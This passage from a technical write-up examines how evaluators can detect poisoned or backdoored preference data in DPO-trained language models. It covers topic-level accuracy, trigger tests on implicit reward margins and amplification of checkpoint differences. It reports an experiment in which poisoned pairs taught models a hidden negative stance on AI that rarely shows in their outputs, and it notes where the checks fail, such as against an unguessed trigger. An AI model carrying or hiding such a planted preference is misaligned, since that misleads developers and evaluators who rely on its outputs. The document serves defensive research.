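**Accuracy on trusted pairs** can reveal widespread damage, such as the fall to 55% that Wu and colleagues saw with ordinary DPO in their tests of Dr. DPO. But without a clean model for comparison, an evaluator can't tell whether the 55% is due to bad labels or a difficult test. A narrow attack barely changes overall accuracy: in the medicine example it falls by only about one point, which could easily be chance in a test with 1,000 pairs.

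**Accuracy by topic** makes the same attack obvious. Out of 20 pairs about the medicine, a clean model should rank about 18 correctly and the poisoned one about 2. This works only if the evaluator tests that topic, and testing many topics produces false alarms. If a clean model's accuracy is 65% on each of 200 topics, with 20 pairs per topic, it will rank 8 or fewer pairs correctly on about four topics by chance. The evaluator should retest suspicious topics with new pairs.

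**Paraphrased pairs** help separate a preference for certain words from a preference for a certain meaning. If the policy favours an answer only when it contains a particular slogan, the margin should shrink when a paraphrase removes the slogan, whereas a preference for flattery should survive rewording. But Razin and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of clean models also lose accuracy on paraphrases, so this check needs a clean model for comparison too.

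To test for a backdoor, an evaluator can compare the implicit reward margin on the same preference pairs with and without a suspected trigger, adding the trigger to the prompt for both the policy and the reference policy. If the trigger lowers the margin from 2 to −3, the modelled preference for the better response falls from 88% to 5%. Repeating the test with harmless phrases of similar length shows how much the margin varies with any change to the prompt.

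This check fails if the evaluator doesn't guess the trigger. If the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase, the evaluator has to write matching pairs on different subjects. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared responses with and without a trigger, but they knew the trigger and examined the model's output, so their results don't show how well implicit margins would expose an unknown trigger.

**Comparing the implicit reward with an explicit reward model** trained on other data requires no labels, so an evaluator can do it for thousands of pairs and look for subjects where the two rewards often disagree. This could expose a problem that nobody thought to test for. It would miss a bias that both rewards share, such as a preference for long answers, and poisoned pairs that both training sets copied from the same public source.

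Disagreement is also common in ordinary models. Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on data in which they had not flipped any labels, and found that its flip weight predicted when an independent reward model would disagree with the recorded label, with an AUROC of 0.78. This supports using a second reward to choose pairs for review, but people still have to decide which reward is right.

### The implicit reward and the model's own verdict

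An evaluator can also ask the trained model which of two responses is better and compare its answer with the implicit reward. The two may differ because the model has both responses in its prompt when it answers, while the implicit reward is computed for each response separately.

Song and colleagues tested both measures on Anthropic's test data. When asked directly, a DPO-trained Qwen3.5 model agreed with the human label on 62% of pairs. Implicit rewards from the same set of experiments agreed with it on 68–69%, depending on how the training data had been cleaned. On 191 test pairs that Gemini considered mislabelled, the model's direct answers contradicted the human label 79% of the time and the implicit rewards 64–70% of the time. The implicit rewards therefore matched the human labels more often, even where the labels were apparently wrong, plausibly because DPO fits the implicit reward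 directly to such labels.

With accuracies of 62% and 69%, the two measures could agree on anything from 31% to 93% of pairs. An evaluator would need to compare the measures pair by pair and then examine where the disagreements cluster. Even if the measures agreed, the model could still be poisoned, because poisoned training might change its verdicts as well as its implicit reward.

### A learned preference that rarely appears in the output

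In the BenchDoor paper, Wu and colleagues also tested poisoning through DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B for one pass on Anthropic's data, with poison in 10% of the pairs. The poisoned prompts concerned AI. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. They measured attack success as the share of negative responses to new prompts about AI:

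| Model | Attack success before DPO | Attack success after DPO | Poisoned training pairs with the chosen response more probable, before | Same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1% | 30% | 6.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |

The last two columns show likelihood ranking, but they also give a lower bound on implicit reward accuracy. Assuming that the starting checkpoint was also the reference policy, any pair that goes from the wrong order to the right one has a positive implicit margin, because the chosen response has gained probability relative to the rejected one. At least 92% of Pythia's poisoned pairs and 98% of Qwen's changed order in this way. The implicit reward therefore matched the poisoned preference almost completely, although only 7% of Qwen's responses showed that preference.

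Wu and colleagues suggest that the attack success was low because DPO trains relative preferences. A negative answer can become more probable than the rejected answer in its pair while other neutral answers remain more probable than both. But they measured the ranking on training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts, so part of the gap between the two may come from poor generalisation. Measuring implicit margins on new pairs about AI would help separate these explanations. They also ran each experiment only once, so the difference between the two models may be partly chance.

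Sampling a few responses from the Qwen model might not reveal the attack, but testing implicit margins on the poisoned pairs would have exposed it. The model's helpfulness score on an ordinary benchmark also rose from 58.2% to 76.5% after the poisoned training, which would encourage a developer to keep using the data.

### Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints

If training has made an unwanted response more probable but still rare, an evaluator can exaggerate the change before sampling. The amplified policy is

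π_amp(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^α.

At α = 1 this is the trained policy, and a larger α exaggerates every change that training made. The term in brackets equals exp(r̂/β), so the amplified policy is proportional to π_ref exp(α r̂/β). This is the optimal RLHF policy for the implicit reward when the KL coefficient is β/α instead of β. Amplification therefore means optimising the implicit reward with a weaker KL penalty and looking at what the resulting policy writes.

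Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 10,000 and changes the other probabilities very little. An evaluator would expect to see that answer about once in 10,000 samples. It makes up about 1% of samples if α is 2, and about half if α is 3.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate for the poisoned Qwen model. If every negative answer about AI had become more likely by the same factor, setting α to 2 would raise the share of such answers from 7% to about 36%. In practice the factor would differ between answers, so the true share could be higher or lower.

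Sampling whole responses from this formula is impractical because the evaluator would have to sum over every possible response. The evaluator can instead apply the formula to each next token and normalise the probabilities at every step, which approximates the formula's distribution over complete responses. A large α can produce broken text because it magnifies small random changes in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

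Amplification also exaggerates intended changes, such as new formatting or more frequent refusals, so people still have to decide which behaviours are harmful. Like the other checks, it needs the right reference policy. It can miss a backdoor if no prompt contains the trigger, because training may have barely changed the probability of the harmful response on those prompts, leaving little to amplify.
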